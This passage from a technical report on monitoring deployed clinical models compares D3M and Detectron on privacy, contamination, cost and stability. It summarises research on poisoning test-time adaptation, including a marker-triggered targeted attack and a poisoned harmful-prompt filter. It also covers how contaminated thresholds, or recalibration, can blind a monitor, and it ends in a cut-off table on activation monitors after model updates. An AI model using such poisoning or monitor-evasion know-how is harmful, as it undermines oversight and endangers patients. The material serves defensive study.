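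Real measurements are correlated, which lowers these figures. If the 900 measurements carry only as much information as 90 independent ones, the figure for a batch of 50 is 83%, which is still high enough to matter. After an alarm, a hospital may want to send the batch's averages to the developers to help them look for the cause. Averages over so few patients should get nearly the same protection as the records.

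### Differential privacy

Attacks can show that a system leaks, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe, since a better one may come along. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against all attacks of this type. A randomised procedure $\mathcal A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and every set $S$ of possible results,

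$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Changing one person's data can make any result at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ this factor is about 1.1, so the person's data have little effect on the result. The factor is 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$.

Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. The share of members an attacker finds can't exceed $e^\varepsilon$ times the false positive rate, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=1$ and a 1% false positive rate, the limit is about 2.7% plus $\delta$.

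The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is to clip each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$, so that no one person can move the parameters far, and then add random noise to hide the remaining influence. Abascal and colleagues cite earlier work in which the likelihood ratio attack did no better than guessing against networks trained this way, even at $\varepsilon=8$.

Training the base model privately would protect source patients far more than the choice of monitor can, though it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. It suits D3M better than Detectron, because Detectron trains its working copies on the source data again. Unless that training is also private, each copy again exposes information about source patients until the operator deletes it.

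The private training has to cover the whole network. Abascal and colleagues privately trained only the last layer, on top of an extractor that had been trained without privacy protection on some of the same images. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the guarantee should have kept an attacker from identifying more than 1.7% of the overlapping images at a 1% false positive rate, but the TMI attack identified 8.5%. Developers would make the same mistake if they privately trained D3M's last layer on top of an ordinary extractor trained on the same patients.

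### What adaptation shows about new patients

The best evidence on new patients comes from test-time adaptation. Li and colleagues made Tent and four related methods differentially private by clipping each input's gradient and adding noise to every update. They adapted a network trained on ImageNet to 15 kinds of corrupted photograph in a row, without resetting it. With no adaptation, its average accuracy was 55.0%.

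The accuracies below are from the paper, for Tent with $\delta=10^{-6}$. The last column, derived from the paper's privacy theorem, gives the largest share of new inputs that any attacker could identify at a 1% false positive rate.

| Privacy level | Accuracy | Limit on inputs identified |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 60.8% | None |
| $\varepsilon=20$ | 62.9% | 82% |
| $\varepsilon=15$ | 62.6% | 60% |
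| $\varepsilon=10$ | 62.1% | 32% |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | about 58.5% | 1.8% |

The private versions with weaker guarantees beat the original because they clip each photograph's gradient. Without clipping, a few photographs with enormous gradients dominate the updates. Tent with clipping and no noise reaches 64.9%. Clipping the average gradient of the whole batch doesn't help, because one extreme photograph has already set its direction. Leaving out photographs with large gradients helps slightly less than clipping those gradients.

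The accuracy lost to privacy should therefore be measured from 64.9%, which gives a loss of 2.8 points at $\varepsilon=10$ and about 6.4 at $\varepsilon=1$. The claim that privacy does not reduce accuracy holds only against a baseline that clipping alone would improve. Clipping without noise raised accuracy for all five methods, by 0.1 to 4.1 points. The four related methods all lost accuracy under privacy, by 1.2 to 2.9 points at $\varepsilon=20$, partly because some had to give up filters that choose inputs by looking at the data.

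Private Tent adds little running time. A batch of 64 photographs took 189 milliseconds, compared with 174 for the original. In the slowest case, the time rose 28%, from 230 to 294 milliseconds.

Li and colleagues bound the leakage but don't demonstrate an attack on an adapted model. They infer the risk from attacks on ordinarily trained models and describe their privacy guarantee as theoretical. No one has measured how much an attacker could extract from Tent. Tent changes few parameters and uses each input for a single update, so the actual leakage may be well below the limits in the table.

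### Working copies while they exist

An adapted model stays in service, but the operator can delete Detectron's working copies after each test. If the deletion is complete, including backups and crash logs, the risk that Li and colleagues describe applies only during the test, because no parameters from those copies remain for an attacker to study.

During that time, though, a working copy may be more revealing than an adapted model, because its disagreements with the base model are concentrated on the batch. Someone who stole both models could run a person's record through each and see whether the predictions differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that the copies disagree with the base model on half the batch and on 5% of other patients. A disagreement is then ten times as common for patients in the batch. This attack would need no shadow models, but Ginsberg and colleagues didn't test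 it.

Comparing models is a known attack. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (Varshney and Torra, 2023) describes an intruder who trains models on many candidate datasets and looks for the model whose parameters are closest to the target's. Successive versions of one model should give an intruder more to compare. Abascal and colleagues mention earlier attacks on continuously updated models but don't measure any.

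Private training of the working copies is possible in principle but needs more noise than it does for Tent. Tent uses each input once, while in Detectron's fastest experiment every photograph under test took part in ten training steps, so each step would need about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as much noise for the same privacy guarantee. The calibration runs would need the same noise. It is an open question whether the test would still detect anything.

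### Making D3M's report private

D3M's parameters hold no trace of new patients, so it could reveal information about them only through its reports. The derivation below is not in Nguyen and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their formula for the disagreement rate.

D3M reports the largest disagreement rate among its 5,000 draws. Suppose someone replaces one patient in the batch and keeps the random numbers for everybody else. The labels of the other $m-1$ patients don't change, because D3M handles each patient separately. Each draw's count of disagreements therefore changes by at most one and its rate by at most $1/m$. If no rate moves by more than $1/m$, the largest of them can't either:

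$$|\tilde\phi(D)-\tilde\phi(D')|\le\frac1m.$$

This maximum change is called the sensitivity. A standard result, which Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, set out, says that adding Laplace noise with a scale of the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$ makes a number $\varepsilon$-differentially private, with $\delta=0$. Laplace noise follows a distribution with a sharp peak at zero, and its average size equals its scale. For D3M the scale is

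$$\frac{1}{m\varepsilon},$$

or 0.02 for a batch of 50 at $\varepsilon=1$. If the true rate is 0.40 with one patient and 0.42 with another in that patient's place, no published value is more than 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other.

The noise must be small compared with the change D3M is meant to detect, which is typically 0.05 to 0.10 under a deteriorating shift. At $m=200$ the noise scale is 0.005, so protecting privacy barely affects detection. At $m=50$ the noise exceeds 0.06 in 5% of reports, which would hide some failures. At $m=10$ the scale is 0.1 and the report is nearly useless. D3M works best with 200 patients anyway, so this is not much of a limitation.

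The operator should add the same noise to the reference values, so that the threshold allows for it. The noise also eliminates the excess false alarms that ties cause in small batches, because noisy values practically never tie.

The guarantee covers only one report and one input per person. The Toronto mortality model makes a new prediction every 24 hours, so a patient who stays five days could appear five times, and the combined guarantee would then be $\varepsilon=5$. A hospital that retests its latest 50 patients after every admission would put each patient in 50 reports. It is better to use separate batches with one prediction per patient.

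The $1/m$ bound also requires the network to process each patient independently. Li and colleagues avoided networks with batch normalisation, which can rescale each input according to the others in the batch. In D3M, such a layer is harmless if it uses fixed averages from training. If it recomputes them for each batch, one patient affects every patient's logits and the bound fails.

The noise protects only new patients, not the source patients whose data trained the network or the held-out patients whose inputs set the threshold.

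Detectron has no such simple bound. Replacing one patient changes the data on which the working copy trains, which can change its answers for all the other patients. Without a proven tighter bound, we have to assume that the disagreement rate could move from 0 to 1. The noise would then need a scale of 1 at $\varepsilon=1$, as large as the rate's full range. The usual change is surely much smaller, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case.

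One way around this is to split the patients into small groups, which Detectron works well with. With 50 groups of ten, each patient affects only one group's rate and can change the average of the 50 rates by at most 0.02, the same as for D3M with a single batch of 50. But this takes 500 patients and up to 250 working copies, and with 500 patients D3M would need noise of only 0.002.

The list of disputed patients is harder to protect because its purpose is to single people out, and noise that hid individuals would make it useless. An operator who wants Detectron's report to be private has to withhold the list.

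### Private alarms over time

Testing separate batches ignores evidence that builds up slowly. Change detection methods accumulate it. The classical one, CUSUM, keeps a running score,

$$S_t=\max(0,S_{t-1})+\log\frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)},$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probabilities of an observation $X_t$ before and after the change. The score rises when observations fit the changed state better, and CUSUM raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

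A running score creates a new privacy problem because one patient can affect every later value. Xie and Zhang's private version adds fresh Laplace noise to the score at each step and a single noise value to the threshold, both with a scale of $2\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that replacing one observation can change its contribution. The procedure reveals only the time of the alarm, and the privacy guarantee stays at $\varepsilon$ for each observation however long the monitor runs.

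Privacy can delay the alarm. For a related procedure that covers several data streams, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, derive an upper limit on the average delay whose main term is

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{h\,I},\qquad h=\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta},\,1\right\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms and $I$ measures how different the two states are.

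Suppose a hospital watches for a rise in predicted deaths from 4% to 8% of patients and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 patients. A predicted death adds 0.69 to the score, a predicted survival subtracts 0.04, and $\Delta$ is 0.74. The main term is about 570 patients without privacy, 830 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 1,700 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Privacy doesn't increase it when $\varepsilon$ is about 1.5 or higher.

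The version for several streams would suit a group of hospitals. It adds up their scores, and the noise doesn't have to grow with the number of hospitals because each observation affects only one hospital's score.

These procedures assume that the operator knows both distributions in advance, which is plausible for a rate of predicted deaths but not for 900 laboratory values. They also detect any change, harmful or not. An operator could instead apply the idea to D3M's disagreement rates, whose sensitivity is known, but would have to work out how those rates behave after a failure, which nobody knows before one happens.

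Varshney and Torra doubt that differential privacy suits data that change often, because the privacy losses add up and the added noise degrades the models. They train networks on separate parts of the data and keep those whose parameters nearly coincide, so that an intruder can't tell which part produced them. They take rising uncertainty in these networks' predictions as a sign of drift. In their experiments, this worked about as well as a standard drift detector and better than differentially private models. But after each alarm the method needs true labels and retrains its networks, so new patients' data can enter its models. D3M avoids this by keeping its model's parameters fixed.

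## How deployment data can contaminate a model or its monitor

New patients' data can also make a model or its monitor worse. This contamination happens when deployment data enter a model, training set or reference distribution where they don't belong. Nguyen and colleagues argue that D3M is less exposed to it than Detectron because D3M never retrains. Whether they are right depends mostly on what the system around the monitor keeps after a test.

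| What enters | Where it lodges | How long it lasts | Which monitor it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs with guessed labels | The training set, then every model trained on it | Until someone removes the rows and retrains | Detectron at its next test, D3M at its next retraining |
| A working copy | The deployed model | Until someone restores the old model | Detectron |
| Shifted inputs or reference values | The held-out set or reference distribution | Until someone recalibrates on clean data | Both |
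| Harmful inputs sent on purpose | Whatever parameters or averages change in service | One batch, or longer if the system keeps the changes | Both, but often only for one batch |

### Guessed labels in the training set

Suppose a hospital updates its training set without waiting for outcomes, by saving 1,000 new patients with the base model's own predictions as their labels. If the model is wrong about 20% of them, the next model will be trained to repeat those 200 mistakes. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, list several remedies. One is to learn only from confident predictions, which doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong.

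The saved rows affect Detectron at its next test because each working copy has to fit the source data. A copy is now trained to agree with the base model on 1,000 of the new patients and to disagree with it on 50 others like them. Agreement on a single source row counts for more than disagreement on the whole batch, so disagreement will be hard to achieve. Detectron may then raise no alarm, even though the base model is wrong as often as before.

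D3M doesn't read the training set after launch, so contaminated training data has no effect until the developers train the next version of the model. That version learns to be confident about the new patients, including those it gets wrong. At a temperature of 1, D3M responds only to a loss of confidence, so the monitor too becomes less likely to raise an alarm.

Detectron also creates a contamination risk. When it monitors boosted trees with two classes, it trains its working copies on a table that labels each new patient with the opposite of the base model's prediction. If the base model is correct for 96% of patients, 96% of these labels are wrong. They do little damage during the test because they have a tiny weight, but a faulty script could save this table over the source data and drop the weights. With 200 patients a week, that would add 10,400 rows in a year, about 13% of the enlarged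 hospital-mortality table. The published algorithm doesn't do this, but D3M has an advantage here because it never creates such a table.

Attackers can use the same route. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes a filter for harmful prompts that was retrained on examples derived from user inputs. Once 1% of its training samples were malicious, the filter flagged nearly all harmless prompts of a targeted format.

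### A working copy in service

A single Detectron test does not contaminate the base model, because Ginsberg and colleagues' published algorithm trains only copies of it. The training has a lasting effect only if a person or a script keeps an update.

An ordinary programming error could contaminate the base model. In Python, the usual language for this work, giving a model a second name doesn't copy it. If a programmer forgets to make a real copy, the code trains the base model itself to contradict its earlier predictions.

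A Detectron copy might pass a routine accuracy check, because Detectron stops training it once its performance on source-like data has fallen by more than 5%. The copy loses most of its accuracy on the new patients. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, the base model is right about 48 of 50 new patients, and the copy contradicts it on 12. Even if the copy corrects both of the base model's mistakes, it makes ten new ones and is right about only 40 patients.

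Someone might also deliberately deploy a copy of the model that a monitoring method has adapted. The accuracy estimator by Lee and colleagues, for example, adapts a copy to the new inputs. Such adaptation can improve the copy or ruin it, and without labels an operator may not be able to tell which.

D3M makes no copies, but if the hospital responds to an alarm by retraining or adapting the model on unchecked data, contamination can enter at that point instead of during the test.

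### A contaminated threshold

An operator can contaminate either monitor's reference distribution without retraining. Suppose ten hospitals contribute 100 reference values each, but one had already switched to a new scanner on which the model performs poorly. All 100 of its values are higher than the other 900.

At a 5% significance level, only the top 50 of the 1,000 values reach the threshold. If the data were clean, the threshold would lie near the top of the unshifted values, and the monitor would detect almost every batch from the new scanner. Contamination raises the threshold to the median of the 100 bad values, so the monitor detects only about half of those batches.

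More generally, if a share $c$ of the reference values comes from the shift and exceeds all the rest, the detection rate for that shift is about $\alpha/c$ once $c$ is larger than $\alpha$. Below that point, detection hardly suffers, but the false positive rate falls to $(\alpha-c)/(1-c)$. At the 5% level, this gives:

| Contaminated share | Detection of the same shift | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
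| 0% | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| 3% | Nearly 100% | 2% |
| 5% | Nearly 100% | About 0% |
| 10% | 50% | About 0% |
| 20% | 25% | About 0% |

Detectron's reference distribution has only 100 values, so ten bad ones do as much harm as 100 do in D3M's.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking after calibration for a false positive rate that is too high. That check would miss this kind of contamination, which makes the rate too low. An operator should be suspicious of both. If the true false positive rate is 5%, the chance of no alarms in 100 independent unshifted batches is less than 1%.

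The harm is much smaller if the shifted patients are spread through the held-out set. D3M draws its reference batches from that set at random, so if 10% of the patients are shifted, a batch of 200 contains about 20 of them. If a fully shifted batch has a disagreement rate 0.10 higher than normal, each reference value and the threshold rise by about 0.01.

Regularly recalibrating a monitor on recent data can hide a model's gradual decline. Suppose a model's disagreement rate rises by 0.01 a month as the model gets worse, and an alarm requires a rise of 0.05. With a fixed reference distribution, the alarm comes after about five months. But if a hospital recalculates the threshold every month from the previous three months of batches, the current rate is always only about 0.02 above the reference average, so the monitor never raises an alarm except by chance, however bad the model becomes.

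Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study a closely related test, which checks single inputs, such as payments that may be fraudulent. Their reference set contains $n_0$ genuine scores and $n_1$ scores from unnoticed outliers. They prove that the false positive rate is at most

$$\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F_1),$$

where $F_1$ is the expected share of the outliers' scores at or below the threshold. In the scanner example, $F_1$ is about 0.51 and the bound is about 0.1%. If the contaminating scores are mostly low, $F_1$ can exceed $1-\alpha$, and the bound then allows extra false alarms. That is possible, but in their experiments on nine datasets, contamination consistently made the test too cautious.

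Some of the highest reference values may be genuine, and deleting those causes extra false alarms. If an operator deletes the top 50 of 1,000 clean values, 9.75% of unshifted batches will exceed the new 5% threshold, nearly twice as many as intended. Bashari and colleagues label a small number of the highest-scoring points and remove only confirmed outliers. In the scanner example, an operator could trace the top 50 values to their hospital and delete them, which would raise detection from 50% to about 97%. An operator who had found the cause would also delete the other 50 affected values.

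### Harmful inputs sent on purpose

Most of the evidence on deliberate contamination comes from research on test-time adaptation, because a service that adapts this way updates its model using whatever data its users send.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that a few malicious images can change a model's predictions for other users' unaltered images. They placed ten malicious images in batches of 200 from ImageNet-C and tried to make the model give one chosen image a particular wrong label. This worked in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. In another experiment, 20 malicious images raised one method's error rate on all the unaltered images from 48% to 79%.

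Malicious data can keep harming a model after the batch that contained it has been processed. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which ten malicious images cut one network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.20% to 41.83%. The attackers had no access to the model's parameters or outputs.

Enough ordinary inputs can largely undo such damage. Cong and colleagues sent another network malicious images followed by 500 ordinary blurred ones, and its accuracy on blurred photographs recovered to about 66%, whether they had sent 50 malicious images or 500. When 500 malicious images came after the ordinary ones, accuracy was only 44%.

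Both experiments overstated what their attacks could do in practice because they gave the attackers unrealistic advantages. In the first, the attackers knew the model's current parameters and everyone else's inputs. In the second, they could send all their malicious images before adaptation began. Su and colleagues tested modified versions of the two attacks without these advantages. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error rate of seven adaptation methods rose from 18.3% without an attack to 20.1% and 21.7% under the modified attacks.

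However, new attacks that Su and colleagues designed for the realistic setting raised the average error to about 36%. Error increased most for simple methods. Tent's error rose from 20% to 74%, while the same network without adaptation had an error of 44%. Two methods that average their parameters over time kept their error below 20%.

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends such attacks to federated systems, in which many devices each adapt a shared model to their own users. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that affects only inputs carrying a marker the attacker has chosen. It succeeded about 90% of the time and withstood existing defences, while the overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal. A monitor that compares that mix with earlier predictions, as black-box shift detection does, would have little to detect.

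### Forward passes that change a model

A monitor that makes no gradient updates can still change its model, usually through the batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each feature and divide the result by a standard deviation. During training they keep running averages of these statistics, and in ordinary use they apply the stored values without changing them (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024, *MedBN*).

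Software libraries such as PyTorch have a switch between training mode and evaluation mode. If someone leaves the network in training mode, each forward pass normalises the inputs with the current batch's statistics and also updates the stored mean:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\mu_{\text{old}}+w\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

This happens even with gradients turned off. Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the new patients average 14, and $w$ is 0.1, a common setting. The stored mean is 10.4 after one batch and 12.6 after ten. A value of 12 used to be one standard deviation above the mean and is now 0.3 standard deviations below it. The model's predictions can therefore change even though its weights haven't. D3M's draws change with them, while its threshold still comes from the old averages.

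A single strange batch also affects the stored averages long after it arrives. It makes up 10% of them at first, and its share takes another 22 batches, or five months of weekly tests, to fall below 1%.

Running the model in training mode can hide a shift from the monitor, because the model then subtracts each batch's own mean. If every patient's value is four units higher than before, the subtraction removes the difference. Adaptation methods do this deliberately to improve predictions. But if the model that serves patients uses fixed averages, a monitor in training mode is checking a version that normalizes data differently.

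This matters for D3M because Nguyen and colleagues use ResNets in their image experiments, and ResNets normally contain batch normalisation. D3M's parameters and averages stay fixed only if the operator sets these layers to evaluation mode.

The attack experiments confirm that avoiding gradient updates is not enough to protect a model. The method whose accuracy fell from 76.20% to 41.83% makes no gradient updates and only adjusts stored averages. The most vulnerable of the six methods Wu and colleagues tested makes no gradient updates either. It normalises each batch with that batch's own statistics, and the attack succeeded against it in 99.5% of trials, partly because the attack was designed around those statistics. This method carries nothing over to the next batch, so the harm is limited to the attacked batch.

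Park and colleagues propose MedBN, a simple defence that uses the median of the batch instead of the mean. If a batch contains the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and a malicious 1,000, the mean is 208 but the median is still 10. An attacker who controls fewer than half of the values can't push the median outside the range of the ordinary values.

With the same forward-only method, MedBN cut the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 19.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 97.8% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, it raised the error rate from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. The protection weakens as the attacker's share of the batch grows. When 40% of a CIFAR-10-C batch was malicious instead of 20%, the attack succeeded 38% of the time.

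Wu and colleagues tried a different defence, mixing the stored training averages with those of the new batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C began to fall when the stored averages had a weight above 60%, so an adaptation method can't rely on them completely. A monitor can use the stored averages alone because it only has to check the model, not repair it. D3M therefore doesn't need MedBN if its layers are in evaluation mode.

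### What an attacker could do to a monitor

The attacks on adaptation work because inputs in a batch affect one another's predictions or because the system keeps what it learns from them. D3M's parameters and averages are fixed, so inputs don't affect one another's predictions and the system doesn't learn from them.

An attacker could still influence the verdict on a batch. Replacing one input in a batch of $m$ changes D3M's disagreement rate by at most $1/m$, so ten hostile inputs in a batch of 200 could move it by up to 0.05. That might be enough to cause a false alarm or hide a mild failure. The next batch would be unaffected.

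Detectron doesn't limit an input's influence in this way, because each input helps to train the copies that then make predictions for the whole batch. Clipping each input's gradient would restrict its influence on a copy, though it's unknown how much this would weaken detection. The influence also ends with the test if the operator deletes the copies. The published experiments on Detectron and D3M include no hostile inputs, so they don't show which monitor is easier to fool.

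The danger is greater if an alarm automatically starts retraining. An attacker who can trigger alarms could then control when the model is retrained, and might supply some of the training data. This applies equally to D3M and Detectron.

### Safeguards

The operator should freeze the base model's parameters and also set the network to evaluation mode, because freezing alone doesn't stop batch normalisation from updating its running averages.

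An operator can check whether a test has altered the deployed model by comparing the model's checksum before and after the test. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The comparison can detect changes caused by a working copy that still shares memory with the original, or by a layer left in training mode. The checksum has to cover the model's stored averages, which PyTorch doesn't count as parameters. Matching checksums don't prove that the model was uncontaminated before the test.

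Separate stores keep deployment data out of the training set. The monitor should have read-only access to the source data, and the system that serves patients shouldn't be able to load anything from the folder of working copies. New inputs should go in their own store, with a column that distinguishes observed outcomes from guesses. For the mortality model, this means waiting two weeks before adding a patient's record to the training set. Most of these barriers are needed for Detectron, so D3M's operator has fewer chances to make a mistake.

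Both monitors need versioned reference sets. Each version should record which model and settings produced the values, and which hospital and dates the inputs came from. The operator should add new data only from periods in which observed outcomes confirm that the model was working, and should keep the old versions. For a while after each recalibration, the operator can test every batch against both the old threshold and the new one. If only the old one triggers an alarm, the operator has to find out whether the patient population has changed harmlessly or the new reference set includes data from a period when the model was failing.

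## Cost and stability in continuous operation

A monitor that runs for years has to run on the hospital's computers, keep false alarms to a tolerable number and keep working when the base model changes. Nguyen and colleagues say that Detectron's fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and could be destabilising, but they measured neither. They give running times only for the work before deployment, which took under 5 minutes for heart disease, under 10 for CIFAR-10, and under an hour each for Camelyon17 and hospital mortality. Ginsberg and colleagues mostly report the number of training batches instead of running times. Neither paper reports running times for both monitors on the same deployment batch, so the comparison below is an estimate.

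### One batch through each monitor

Suppose 50 Camelyon17 images arrive, and both monitors use a ResNet18, the network that Ginsberg and colleagues trained for this task. D3M runs each image through the network once, then samples 10,000 sets of logits per image, half for the base model's prediction and half for the draws. This requires a million random numbers in total, which is little work compared with the roughly 300 million multiplications the network does for a single image.

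Detectron requires training, which follows each forward pass with a backward pass to compute the gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on one image takes about as much computation as three forward passes. The short test in the table uses ten training batches of 512 images, as in the CIFAR runtime experiment. The longest test trains five copies for ten epochs each on 50,000 images.

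| | Detectron, short test | Detectron, longest test | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images processed | 5,120 | 2.5 million | 50 |
| Work, in forward passes | About 15,000 | 7.5 million | 50 |
| Working memory | 2–3 GB | 2–3 GB | About 0.1 GB |
| Estimated time | 14 seconds | 1.9 hours | Under 0.1 seconds |

Detectron does between 300 and 150,000 times as much work as D3M. The range is wide because Ginsberg and colleagues did not try the short test on tissue images, which may need more training. The times are based on the nearest available measurement, the 174 milliseconds that Li and colleagues reported for one Tent update on 64 photographs. Those photographs are larger and Tent's updates change fewer parameters, so the real times could differ severalfold.

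Training needs more memory than a forward pass alone because it has to keep every layer's output for the backward pass. A forward pass can discard each output once the next layers have used it. For each parameter, training also stores a gradient and, with the optimiser Ginsberg and colleagues used, two running averages. These raise the memory for the network itself from 45 MB to about 180 MB. Smaller training batches would save memory, but the operator would also have to calibrate with the smaller batches.

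D3M's overhead can be even lower than in the table. The base model already runs on every patient to make its prediction. If the system saves the mean and variance of each logit at that point, D3M can sample later without running the network again. For a mortality model with two classes, that means saving four numbers per patient instead of 900 measurements.

A faster test doesn't always raise an alarm sooner. The average hospital in the mortality study needs about two weeks to collect 200 patients, so it matters little whether the test then takes a second or two hours. Detectron can work with batches of 20, which the same hospital could collect in a day and a half. Computing time matters more for a service that receives thousands of inputs an hour.

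Both monitors can give different verdicts when run twice on the same batch. In the earlier example of ten patients, D3M's result reaches the threshold about half the time, so the verdicts of two runs would differ about half the time. Detectron's result depends on the random order and choice of its training images. An operator can make D3M repeatable by saving the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Saving the seed may not be enough for Detectron, because graphics processors sometimes add numbers in a different order from run to run, and training can magnify the tiny differences that result.

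### The cost D3M pays in advance

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M moves computation earlier rather than removing it. This computation includes the searches for settings and the rejected runs described above. Because results vary between seeds, a fair trial of each setting takes several runs. Their Camelyon17 work used GPUs with 80 GB of memory to fit the largest networks in the search. They don't say whether the running time of under an hour includes that search or covers a single run.

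If a single run takes up to an hour, a developer who tries 50 combinations of settings for D3M, with three seeds each, needs up to 150 hours. Calibrating Detectron takes 100 rounds, or about 190 hours with the longest test, so D3M takes less total time from the start. But with the short test, Detectron's calibration takes only 23 minutes and each later test 14 seconds. D3M's total time would then fall below Detectron's only after more than four years of hourly tests, or more than 700 years of weekly ones.

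Where the computing happens may matter more than the total amount. A ward terminal can run D3M but may be unable to train a network, and Nguyen and colleagues defend D3M's early computation mainly for such settings. Detectron can also slow the base model if both share a graphics processor, so a hospital that needs fast predictions should run the tests on a separate machine.

If a hospital bought its 30 models, each vendor can search for D3M's settings once and reuse them for all its customers, though the hospital may still need to recalibrate on its own patients. If the hospital built the models itself, 30 searches of 150 hours each would occupy one graphics processor for about six months, and new versions of the models could require new searches. Weekly Detectron tests for all 30 models would take between seven minutes and 57 hours of computing each week.

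Nguyen and colleagues note that an earlier monitor, by Yu and Aizawa (2019), trains two output layers to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The monitor needs only a forward pass after deployment, but the training alters the classifier's decision boundaries and reduces its accuracy.

### Models that keep learning

The strongest evidence that updates can destabilise a system comes from test-time adaptation, where each update starts from the result of the last one. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how errors accumulate until the model predicts only a few classes, whatever the input. This can happen without an attacker because the model learns from its own predictions. If it is slightly biased towards one class, the next update can strengthen that bias.

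This collapse would be hard to notice in a mortality model, because a model that predicts survival for everyone is still usually right and can be extremely confident. D3M at a temperature of 1 would not flag it.

A common safeguard keeps two copies of the model. The student learns from every batch, while the teacher, whose predictions guide the student, is a slow average of the student's parameters:

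$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow a\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

If $a = 0.999$ and the student moves to a bad set of parameters and stays at it, the teacher moves about 10% of the way there after 100 updates, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Averaging therefore delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports experiments in which such teachers worked on streams of the usual length but failed to stop errors from accumulating on long ones. A fixed teacher often prevented collapse but sometimes slowed adaptation.

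Another remedy is to restore the original model at regular intervals, which erases accumulated errors. Lim and colleagues object that a fixed timetable ignores the actual risk of collapse and that a full reset throws away useful adaptation. They propose a method for choosing when to reset and which parts of the model to restore.

A model that adapts continuously does not always collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) describes a test of three methods on 256 batches with six kinds of image corruption and no resets. Two of the corruptions returned after 160 batches of other images. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.37% to 76.37% on one and from 86.52% to 86.67% on the other, while the other two methods stayed within 0.1 points of their earlier results. The test is weak evidence about longer streams. Its 256 batches would cover almost five years of operation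 at one batch a week, but just over four hours at one a minute.

Monitoring a model that keeps changing is harder than monitoring a fixed one. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) tracks the share of inputs on which the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 labelled source examples, and the threshold flags 60 of those errors and 40 correct predictions. The false alarms make up 4% of all examples. If the threshold later flags 30% of new inputs, the monitor subtracts the 4% to get a lower bound of about 26% on the error rate.

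The subtraction is valid only if, in the new data, the share of predictions that are flagged but correct does not exceed its original 4% by more than the share of errors that the threshold misses. Checking this requires labeled data from after deployment.

A fixed threshold soon stops working because Tent lowers uncertainty whether or not the predictions are right. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each updated model on the same labelled source examples and choose a new threshold. The monitor needs no new labels, but it isn't source-free because it has to keep those examples, of which there were 1,000 in their experiments.

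The alarm worked well in most tests. On photographs with severe noise, it went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method, and it stayed silent on unshifted photographs. In another test, a very high learning rate made Tent collapse. The model soon put every photograph in the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. But for methods that adapt only the last layer, the alarm failed under severe shifts because uncertainty was a poor guide. The distance from an input's features to the nearest class worked better as a score.

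These findings matter for any pipeline that keeps its updates, including one that adapts the model after a D3M alarm. They matter much less for Detectron, which starts every test from the original base model.

### When the base model changes

Developers eventually replace the base model, and the old alarm threshold no longer applies. Suppose the old model had an average disagreement rate of 0.40 on unshifted batches and a threshold of 0.45. If the new model averages 0.30, the rate must rise by 0.15 instead of 0.05 to trigger an alarm at the old threshold. If the new model averages 0.50, the alarm will sound on almost every unshifted batch.

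Each time the model is updated, both monitors need stored data again to recalibrate, and D3M also needs it to train the new last layer. A hospital that gets a new model every three months depends on somebody's stored data four times a year, even if its monitor reads none between updates. D3M's calibration can be quick, because it can run each held-out input through the network once and reuse the result in all 1,000 rounds.

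Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested a related kind of monitor, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal values to detect, for example, harmful requests or personal information. Duan trained these activation monitors on two models, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Duan measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC) and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

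| Update | Median AUC loss | Share with a big drop | Share with AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
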